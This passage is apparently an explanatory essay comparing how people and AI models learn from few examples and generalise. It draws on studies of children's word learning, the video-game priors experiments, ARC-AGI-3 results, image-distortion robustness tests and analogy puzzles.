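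Selection could also favour an expectation that objects are solid, because that was useful in every generation, but it could not supply things that vary from child to child, such as the word "spoon" or a grandmother's face. It does not need to supply everything that stays constant, either. Almost every monkey sees faces from its first day, so genes that merely draw its gaze towards them, or towards whatever moves and feeds it, would normally be enough for face patches to form. Three monkeys raised by people in welding masks never developed face patches, perhaps because they had no faces to look at.

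## Learning something new from a few examples

The claim that people learn from few examples mixes up the number of examples of the new thing with how much the learner already brings to them. A child who sees a single picture of a giraffe also draws on the animals, drawings and words they already know, and on whatever evolution supplied.

Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a child hears a new word that could have any of 1,024 meanings, and each example rules out half of the meanings still possible. The child needs ten examples to find the right one. Another child, who has already learned that objects with the same name usually have the same shape, starts with only four plausible meanings and needs two examples. Both children learn equally well from each example, so the difference comes only from what they knew beforehand.

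### Names heard once

*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) repeats a common claim that infants can learn a word from one exposure and still know it a week later. The classic evidence comes from older children. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a teacher ask three- and four-year-olds for the "chromium" tray, not the red one, when the only trays were red and olive green. About a week later, many of the children still knew something about the word, though often not exactly which colour it meant. Lori Markson and Paul Bloom taught children of this age a made-up name for an unfamiliar object, and a month later the children picked out the right object far more often than by chance. They remembered equally well which object the experimenter's uncle had given her, so this ability isn't special to words.

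Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson (2008) got a very different result with two-year-olds. They showed each child two familiar objects and one strange one, and asked for something with an unfamiliar name. The children were very good at picking the strange object, but five minutes later they mostly couldn't match the names to the objects. They remembered some of the names only when the experimenter had also held up the object and named it.

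The studies differ in the children's ages and in how many words the children had to learn at once, so both results can be right. But Horst and Samuelson's experiment shows that picking the right object is poor evidence that a child has learned its name. A toddler who knows "cup" and "shoe" can find the third object by elimination and still remember nothing about the new word.

Some of the knowledge that lets people learn from one example comes from earlier labels. Linda Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching a small group of 17-month-olds the names of four made-up kinds of object. The objects of each kind had the same shape. Afterwards, when the toddlers heard a new name for an object, they applied it to other objects of the same shape. They also learned nouns outside the laboratory faster than toddlers who had no lessons.

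Qiu and Leong's own experiment shows how much this preference for shape helps, and where it fails. They showed 24 children aged five to seven six pairs of unfamiliar objects for each new category, for six seconds a pair. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six of the pairs, for example by saying that both objects were "modis", and said "Look at these!" about the rest. The children then picked the modis out of 12 new pictures. A neural network learned the same categories. In "easy" sets, the pairs made the defining feature stand out, while in "hard" sets other features varied too. These are the scores with one labelled pair:

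| What defines the category | Children, easy | Network, easy | Children, hard | Network, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 81% | 72% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 56% | 100% |

More labels did not reliably help the children. On the hard size categories, they scored only 48% even when the experimenter had labelled every pair. So children learn quickly from one label only when the category is the kind they expect.

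The comparison with the network is rough. The network went through its material 200 times, and the researchers told it, but not the children, whether the objects in each unlabelled pair matched. The children's score also counts only the modis they found, so wrong picks don't lower it.

### One drawing of a letter

The best-known test of one-shot learning in adults uses handwritten characters from the collection on which Vinyals and colleagues tested their network. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) showed people one drawing of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find the same character among 20 characters drawn by someone else. People made mistakes 4.5% of the time, compared with 8% and 13.5% for two neural networks and 3.3% for a program that the researchers designed for the task.

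Their program was built to treat a character as a set of pen strokes, and it had learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how they tend to join. Given one drawing, it infers which strokes probably produced the drawing, then estimates how likely a person making those strokes again would be to produce each of the 20 candidates. The adults had been writing for most of their lives. Both needed only one drawing because they could use prior knowledge of how people write.

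One example also can't show how varied a category is. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found that preschoolers who heard a made-up name for one Dalmatian often applied it to other dogs. Those who heard it for three Dalmatians mostly kept it for Dalmatians, as though it would be an odd coincidence for all three examples of a word meaning "dog" to be that breed.

Yaniv Morgenstern, Filipp Schmidt and Roland Fleming (2019) studied this with 500 people and 20 families of unfamiliar shapes. Participants saw one example or 16 and judged whether a new shape belonged with them. Their judgements depended systematically on how many examples they saw and how much these differed. With 16 examples, two computer models that used a fixed set of visual features matched people's answers well. With one example, the models matched people only if the researchers changed how much each feature counted for each shape.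 People seem to work out what is distinctive about a single object, and not just measure its overall similarity to others. But they still have to guess the limits of the category, and they base that guess on what they already know about how things vary.

### Learning to drive

In 2020 LeCun said that most people learn to drive in about 30 hours because they already have a physical model of how the car will behave, according to VentureBeat. A reinforcement-learning program that starts from nothing has to make thousands of mistakes to find out which decisions are harmful, whereas a teenager knows without trying it that driving off a cliff is a bad idea.

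In a November 2025 interview with Patel titled *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that people learn to drive in ten hours, a point he credited to LeCun. He said that learner drivers can correct themselves without an outside teacher because they sense at once how well or badly they are doing. He compared this sense to a "value function", the part of a reinforcement-learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known.

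Ten hours of practice is probably too low an estimate for learning to drive, at least well enough to pass a test. Britain's driving agency has reported that people who pass have had an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of other practice. Learning continues after the test. Daniel Mayhew and colleagues found that collision rates among new drivers in Nova Scotia fell steeply over the first months. Learners also get a good deal of supervision in the narrow sense, since the person in the passenger seat tells them when to brake and which lane to take.

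A 17-year-old has also been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, 3,000 times the 30 hours spent learning to drive. In that time, they have judged the speed of approaching cars, steered a bicycle and learned what red lights mean. So the 30 hours are the time it takes to connect existing skills to a steering wheel and pedals.

Sutskever suggests that background knowledge may not fully explain how people learn from a few examples. He accepts that evolution may have equipped people well for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for millions of years. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, they "might have just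 better machine learning, period."

This is a good argument against explaining everything by inherited knowledge of particular subjects, but it is weaker evidence for a better learning rule, because a new skill can make use of old ones. Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading takes over parts of the brain that evolved for recognising objects, and something similar could be true of mathematics. People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and kept the versions that other people could learn. Hardly anyone learns algebra quickly from scratch, since it usually comes after years of schooling.

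Sutskever's own example raises the same difficulty. He imagines two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current AI models resemble the first. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said such students have the "it" factor. He believes some general principle of learning explains this factor, but said circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail. Without those details, we can't tell whether such a principle or better preparation that nobody has measured explains the second student's success.

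### A video game without the usual cues

Researchers can test how much people rely on earlier knowledge by making some of it unusable. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a simple game in which a figure has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They told players only to finish quickly using the arrow keys. They then redrew the game to hide particular cues without changing its layout or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

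| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
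| All these cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. Players relied even more on two general expectations, that things which stand out from the background are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. When all the cues were missing, they moved around almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

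Hiding cues might also have made the game harder to see, regardless of what the player knew. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions to a reinforcement-learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they could be used for made no significant difference to the program's performance. The program took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar-looking patches in similar ways.

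The program played a smaller game than people did, because the full one was too hard for it, and the researchers averaged only the runs that succeeded. People and the program can be compared directly on another small game, which people finished in about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program needed about 4 million either way, so people were still about 600 times as efficient without the familiar pictures. That doesn't show that their learning rule is 600 times as good, because they still knew that arrow keys move a figure, that unsupported things fall and that games have goals. Either turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised people's time on the full game from 1.8 minutes to about three.

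Earlier knowledge can also mislead people. In a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program pressing keys at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can now learn from a few examples too. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. One task was to recover a word that had random punctuation inserted between its letters. GPT-3 got about 8% right with only a description of the task, 45% with one example and 67% with many.

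This would count as one-shot learning if a person did it. But GPT-3 had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and the much smaller BabyLM models mostly can't do it. So in language models, the ability to learn from a few examples comes from a great deal of earlier data. The same could be partly true of people, as the toddlers who learned to attend to shape suggest.

### Games without instructions

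The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tries to measure how quickly people and machines learn something unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its newest test, a set of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players get a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but are not told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They kept what they call core knowledge, the term Spelke uses: objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose.

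A player's score for a level depends on the number of moves:

S = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of moves the player took, and h is roughly the median for people who completed that level. A player who takes twice as many moves as h scores 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Players get limited extra credit for taking fewer moves than h, and later levels count for more.

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave each of them one attempt at each game. It says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each one. It revised or dropped games that were too hard. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which were easier than the private ones. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes,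 so the people who succeeded worked out an unfamiliar game very quickly, but many ordinary adults did not succeed.

In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5% on the private games used to test commercial models. Scores then rose very fast:

| When reported (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
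| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

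In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. In the other set-up, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so keeping the reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models from different companies.

These systems learn a game without changing their weights. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model that does this more explicitly. It tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public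 leaderboard of the ARC Prize competition.

Part of the human lead in March may have come from sight. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games, cleared every level, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the puzzles depend on space, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The foundation disputes that seeing the grid was the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers gave it better software for handling its history. In another game, the same software left it at 0%. Under either explanation, changing how the game reached the model or what the model could remember, without changing its weights, greatly affected how fast it seemed to learn.

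The foundation wrote in its report that "Human reasoning capability is *not* bound by domain knowledge." Dubey's results suggest a limit to this claim. People don't need to know a particular game, but they do need it to contain objects that behave as they expect. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made sure that their games did. Many of the same people would probably fail at a game with all those cues removed.

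Chollet argued in 2019 that a fair measure of intelligence has to control for both built-in knowledge and practice. Limiting the games to core knowledge helps, but it can't equalise what players bring with them. The people in San Francisco had decades of seeing, moving and solving problems, and GPT-6 Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read. We therefore can't tell from the speed of either how much the learner gains from each move, apart from what it already knew. Wood's chick experiments come closer to measuring this, because researchers controlled everything the animals saw from hatching and gave networks similar views, but the chicks still started with what they had inherited.

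## How far human generalisation reaches

Researchers can check whether something lies outside a network's experience if its developer publishes the training data, but nobody keeps such a record for a person. Fog is new to a network trained on photographs of sunny streets, whereas most adults have seen it many times. Blur is also familiar to people, since things much nearer or farther than the one they are looking at are out of focus.

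Line drawings are harder to classify. Most children meet them early, in picture books. In 1962 Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported that they had kept their son away from almost all pictures until he was 19 months old, and had never told him what a picture showed. He could then name most of the familiar objects in a set of line drawings. He seems to have generalised from real things to drawings, but he was one child, and he already knew solid objects well. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood's chicks raised with only a line drawing mostly failed to recognise it even after more than 100 hours, which suggests that knowledge of solid objects matters.

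To test people on something new, researchers therefore often use pictures that hardly anyone sees in daily life, such as photographs with a third of their pixels turned black or white.

### Distorted photographs

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and others at the University of Tübingen degraded photographs in twelve ways and tested people and three well-known neural networks on them. People did better on nearly every kind of distortion. Training a network on one kind made it better than people at that kind but hardly helped with the others. For example, a network trained to recognise photographs covered in black and white specks did badly on photographs with uniform grey noise, which looks much the same to people.

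That lead had mostly gone three years later. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise to limit further processing, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. The best networks beat people on 12 of the sets. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The short viewing time was meant to make the comparison fair to the networks, and people might have done better with more time.

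More training data, up to nearly a billion pictures, helped the networks most, while learning without labels made little difference. Geirhos and colleagues found that eight networks trained without labels generalised about as poorly as ordinary label-trained ones, except that three versions of one method coped better with noise and low contrast. Label-trained networks did just as well when trained on pictures altered in the same ways as theirs, so the alterations explain the improvement. So even if children learn mostly without labels, that alone may not explain why they generalise well.

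Two viewers can also get the same score by making different mistakes. To measure this, the researchers calculated

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures that both viewers get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two people each recognise 90 of 100 pictures. By chance, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If they share five of their ten mistakes, they agree on 90%, and κ is about 0.44. People's mistakes overlapped much more with one another's than with the networks', although networks trained on large amounts of data came closer on sketches and a few other sets. The difference persists, and Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, trace it to the early stages of seeing rather than later ones that involve memory.

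### Children and odd pictures

If people cope with distortion only because they have had so much visual experience, young children should be bad at it. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white, and others were smeared to varying degrees.

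Children aged four to six made more mistakes than adults, even on clear pictures. For example, they recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%. But distortion lowered the children's scores by nearly the same proportion as the adults', and the children did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on about a million photographs. Children of every age also relied on shape, as adults do. When a picture had the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, they mostly answered "cat", while even networks trained on billions of pictures relied more on texture.

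The comparison slightly favours people because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. They did this to avoid frustrating the children, but it excluded pictures that people find hard and networks might find easy.

Huber and colleagues also estimated how many pictures a child has seen, which depends heavily on what counts as a picture. A child of four to six moves their eyes to a new spot about 2.56 times a second, which gives a four-year-old about 150 million views over 16,000 waking hours. If only one view a minute is really new, the total is about a million. On the highest count, a teenager has had 779 million views, while the one network that matched teenagers processed 7.2 billion pictures in training. Another network, trained on 14 million photographs, was about as robust as children of six or seven. A child of six and a half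 who saw something new every eight seconds would have had about 13 million views, so on that count the two are about equally efficient. The researchers think children are more efficient overall, and most of their comparisons support this, but the size of the advantage depends largely on how views are counted.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco tested 128 children aged three to five in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (2024), an early version of their study. The children saw an outline of an object for between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, with distracting patterns before and after it, and chose between two answers. Some outlines were complete, some were distorted and some had pieces missing. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance with every kind of outline at every speed. Three-year-olds beat chance with complete outlines, but at only one speed each with the distorted and broken ones. Networks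 mostly matched only the youngest children, and only in the hardest conditions. The published version, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), reports that networks matched children only after seeing more objects than a child possibly could. Vladislav Ayzenberg, who led the work, concluded in Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI".

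The outlines may have been more familiar to the children than to the networks. A three-year-old has usually seen plenty of drawings, while the smaller networks in the 2024 study had trained on photographs. The ones whose training photographs had been redrawn in various artistic styles did better, as one would expect if familiarity with drawings helps. The study shows that young children are good at recognising outlines, but not how much of that skill is generalisation.

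Experiments with invented objects avoid this problem. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* reports an experiment in which 82 babies aged 6 to 12 months looked at a new object until they lost interest. They then treated other new objects as the same kind of thing if the parts differed but had the same overall arrangement. The babies outperformed several networks chosen for their enormous experience of objects. So babies tend to group unfamiliar objects by overall shape, though the experiment doesn't show whether they learned to do this in their first months or inherited the tendency.

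Familiarity doesn't fully predict recognition, either. In the Indiana University experiment, toddlers recognised silhouettes about as well as photographs but did worse with blurred pictures, although they all had blurred vision as newborns. A silhouette keeps an object's exact outline, which blur destroys.

Some of this ability takes years to develop. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that children don't recognise things in clutter, noise or odd positions as well as adults until at least age ten. Its own experiment used photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white, which are hard to make out. Adults who have seen the original photograph can't help seeing the object in the patches. Children younger than about seven to nine don't get this benefit, even when they have just seen the original. These results conflict with Huber's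 partly because of how performance was measured, since Huber's youngest children looked adult-like only after the researchers allowed for their lower scores on clear pictures. Filling in a picture from knowledge of the original may also be a different skill from recognising an object through specks.

### Where people transfer badly

People generalise much less well across some changes that a computer could easily undo. Turning a photograph of a face upside down removes no information, but it makes the face much harder to recognise. In 1969 Robert Yin tested people's memory for pictures of faces and other things, such as houses. Faces were the easiest to remember when upright and the hardest when upside down. In 1980 Peter Thompson turned the eyes and mouth upside down within a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. The altered face looks grotesque upright, but hardly anyone notices anything wrong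 when the whole picture is upside down.

Hernandez-Garcia attributes this to experience, since people rarely see inverted faces. If that is right, experts on other things should also have trouble recognising them upside down. Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported in 1986 that dog experts, who had spent years looking at upright dogs, were unusually bad at recognising inverted ones. Rachel Robbins and Elinor McKone could not reproduce the effect in 2007. Experience may therefore explain part of the inversion effect, with the rest coming from something particular to faces.

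Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and their colleagues tried to produce expertise in the laboratory. They invented Greebles, computer-drawn figures with knobs and spikes. Each had its own name and belonged to a family. People trained for several hours until they could name an individual Greeble as quickly as its family. Afterwards, a brain area that normally responds to faces responded more strongly to Greebles. Hernandez-Garcia takes the training studies as evidence that people can recognise new objects from many viewpoints, but only after practice with suitable examples. Critics have replied that Greebles look somewhat like faces or bodies, which could be why the face area responded. This objection doesn't change the finding that people needed hours of practice.

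People can struggle to recognise an object from a new angle. Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman showed people computer-drawn objects like bent paper clips, rocking gently around two viewpoints. People later recognised an object best from angles between the two, less well from angles beyond them, and worst when it had turned in a different direction. This pattern would be expected if people store particular views and fill in the gaps between them. But Irving Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein found that people recognise objects from new angles with little difficulty if the objects have distinctive parts, such as a cone joined to a brick. Most everyday objects are more like these than like bent paper clips, so people probably handle new viewpoints better in daily life than in Bülthoff and Edelman's experiment.

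Learning on simple visual tasks can be narrower still. In 1991 Avi Karni and Dov Sagi had people look for a small group of slanted lines among horizontal ones, flashed very briefly in one corner of their view. The participants improved a great deal over several days, but they had to learn again almost from the beginning when the target moved to another corner or the background lines changed direction. A neural network that failed in this way would seem to have memorised its training data.

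People's failure to transfer a visual skill to a new place in their view is not always permanent. In 2008 a team led by Lu-Qi Xiao and Cong Yu trained people to judge contrast in one place and had them practise an unrelated task in a second. Their skill at judging contrast then carried over fully to the second place, although they had never practised it there. The participants had learned something general, but needed some experience of the new place before they could use it there.

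### Infants on slopes

Karen Adolph's experiments with infants show good and bad transfer in the same children. She built a walkway whose middle section could tilt, and encouraged infants to come down it to a parent, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Infants who had just started crawling went headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. Over weeks of crawling, their judgement improved until they went down the safe slopes and either avoided the risky ones or slid down them feet first.

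Then they began to walk, and walked straight over the edge of the same steep slopes. Their judgement took weeks to recover. Adolph found that some new walkers would refuse a steep slope, or slide down it, if she started them on their hands and knees, and would then walk off the edge if she stood them upright a moment later. (The section on feedback from acting in the world describes how much walking practice infants get.)

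Adolph also tested infants who came to the laboratory only a few times, and they judged the slopes as well as those who had come every few weeks. They must have learned from crawling around at home, mostly on flat floors, rather than from practice on slopes. A steep ramp looks very different from a living-room carpet, but a crawler's skill in judging their own balance worked on both. The skill did not carry over to walking, which requires a different kind of balance, even though the ramp looked the same.

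Hernandez-Garcia concludes that people transfer what they know only across "relatively small changes in the data distribution". In his example, a Spanish speaker can use much of their Spanish to learn Italian but very little to learn Mandarin. The evidence from infants suggests that the visible size of a change is a poor guide to whether knowledge will transfer. People cope with big changes in appearance when a skill they already have still applies, and can fail after a small change when it doesn't. This supports the common view that people are robust to everyday variation, but not the idea that they have a general talent for handling the unfamiliar.

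### Whether machines had seen it before

The same question about past experience applies to large image networks, but researchers can change what a network has seen. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and its errors on altered pictures were more like people's than those of most networks. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP had probably seen plenty of black-and-white or low-contrast pictures, but was unlikely to have seen many of the stranger distortions in their tests.

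Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others tested this by retraining CLIP after removing pictures that were too similar to those in the tests, so that it had no closer matches than a network trained on ImageNet would have. Its scores fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies in the training data were not the main reason for its success. The group then removed whole styles, leaving only natural photographs. CLIP did much worse at recognising drawings, paintings and the like, so a good part of its apparent skill with unfamiliar styles had come from seeing those styles in training.

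A CLIP model trained without drawings is in a somewhat similar position to Hochberg and Brooks's son, who had seen hardly any drawings but could still name what they showed. This kind of comparison would properly test the claim about human generalisation, but one boy and a few dozen drawings are weak evidence.

Machines have also been poor at recognising objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of household objects in odd places and at odd angles. Older networks that recognised about 70% of ImageNet's pictures recognised only about 30% of ObjectNet's. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, showed 25 adults 600 ObjectNet photographs in ten categories. The adults recognised 92% when each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and 86% when it appeared for a twentieth. The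 older networks did worse than people at both durations, even after extra training on the ten categories. Without that extra training, CoCa, a newer network trained on pictures with text, matched people at the longer duration and scored slightly higher at the shorter one.

### Puzzles in a new alphabet

People also transfer rules, such as the order of an alphabet. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. If "a b" changes to "a c", for example, "g h" should change to "g i". The same puzzles then came in Greek letters, and finally in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, whose order the players could see. These are the shares each group got right:

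| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Children did as well with symbols as with letters, while every model got worse. The University of Amsterdam, where most of the team works, presented this as a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning, and said that models don't understand that an alphabet is an ordered sequence. The team's follow-up makes that explanation doubtful, at least for Claude 3.5, which could identify which symbol came before or after another about equally well in all three alphabets but struggled to use that knowledge in a puzzle. The researchers also limited each answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to work through the steps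 in writing.

This result comes from 2024 models and is a poor guide to current ones. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level. Games differ from letter puzzles, but both require finding a rule and applying it to something new, which the 2024 models did badly.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for questions that people find easy and current models still get wrong. They wrote questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one model had failed and at least three of four people could answer. Each remaining question has three close variants, with different names, order or layout, which makes 544 questions in 136 families.

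The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a right answer on four tries at each of the four variants, these five succeeded on an average of 86% of the families, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 92%.

Much of that fall comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly, with random mistakes, will get 16 in a row right about 85% of the time, since 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, without calculators or other tools. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because some questions are harder than others, but Kelly and colleagues did not test people for consistency. The exam therefore shows that the best models are not perfectly reliable on easy questions,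 but it does not show that people are more reliable.

People and models make different kinds of mistakes. Before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard, people did best on pictures (84%) and worst on mathematics and following rules (76%). The 18 models averaged 98% on mathematics and rules and 83% on pictures, though on a smaller set of questions. Visual mistakes, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models' vision has improved quickly, however. On an earlier visual test reported by The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45%, a little above three-year-olds and well below six-year-olds. Most other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

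Some errors came from relying too much on the familiar. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. People also made this kind of error. When the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people answering named a real treaty.
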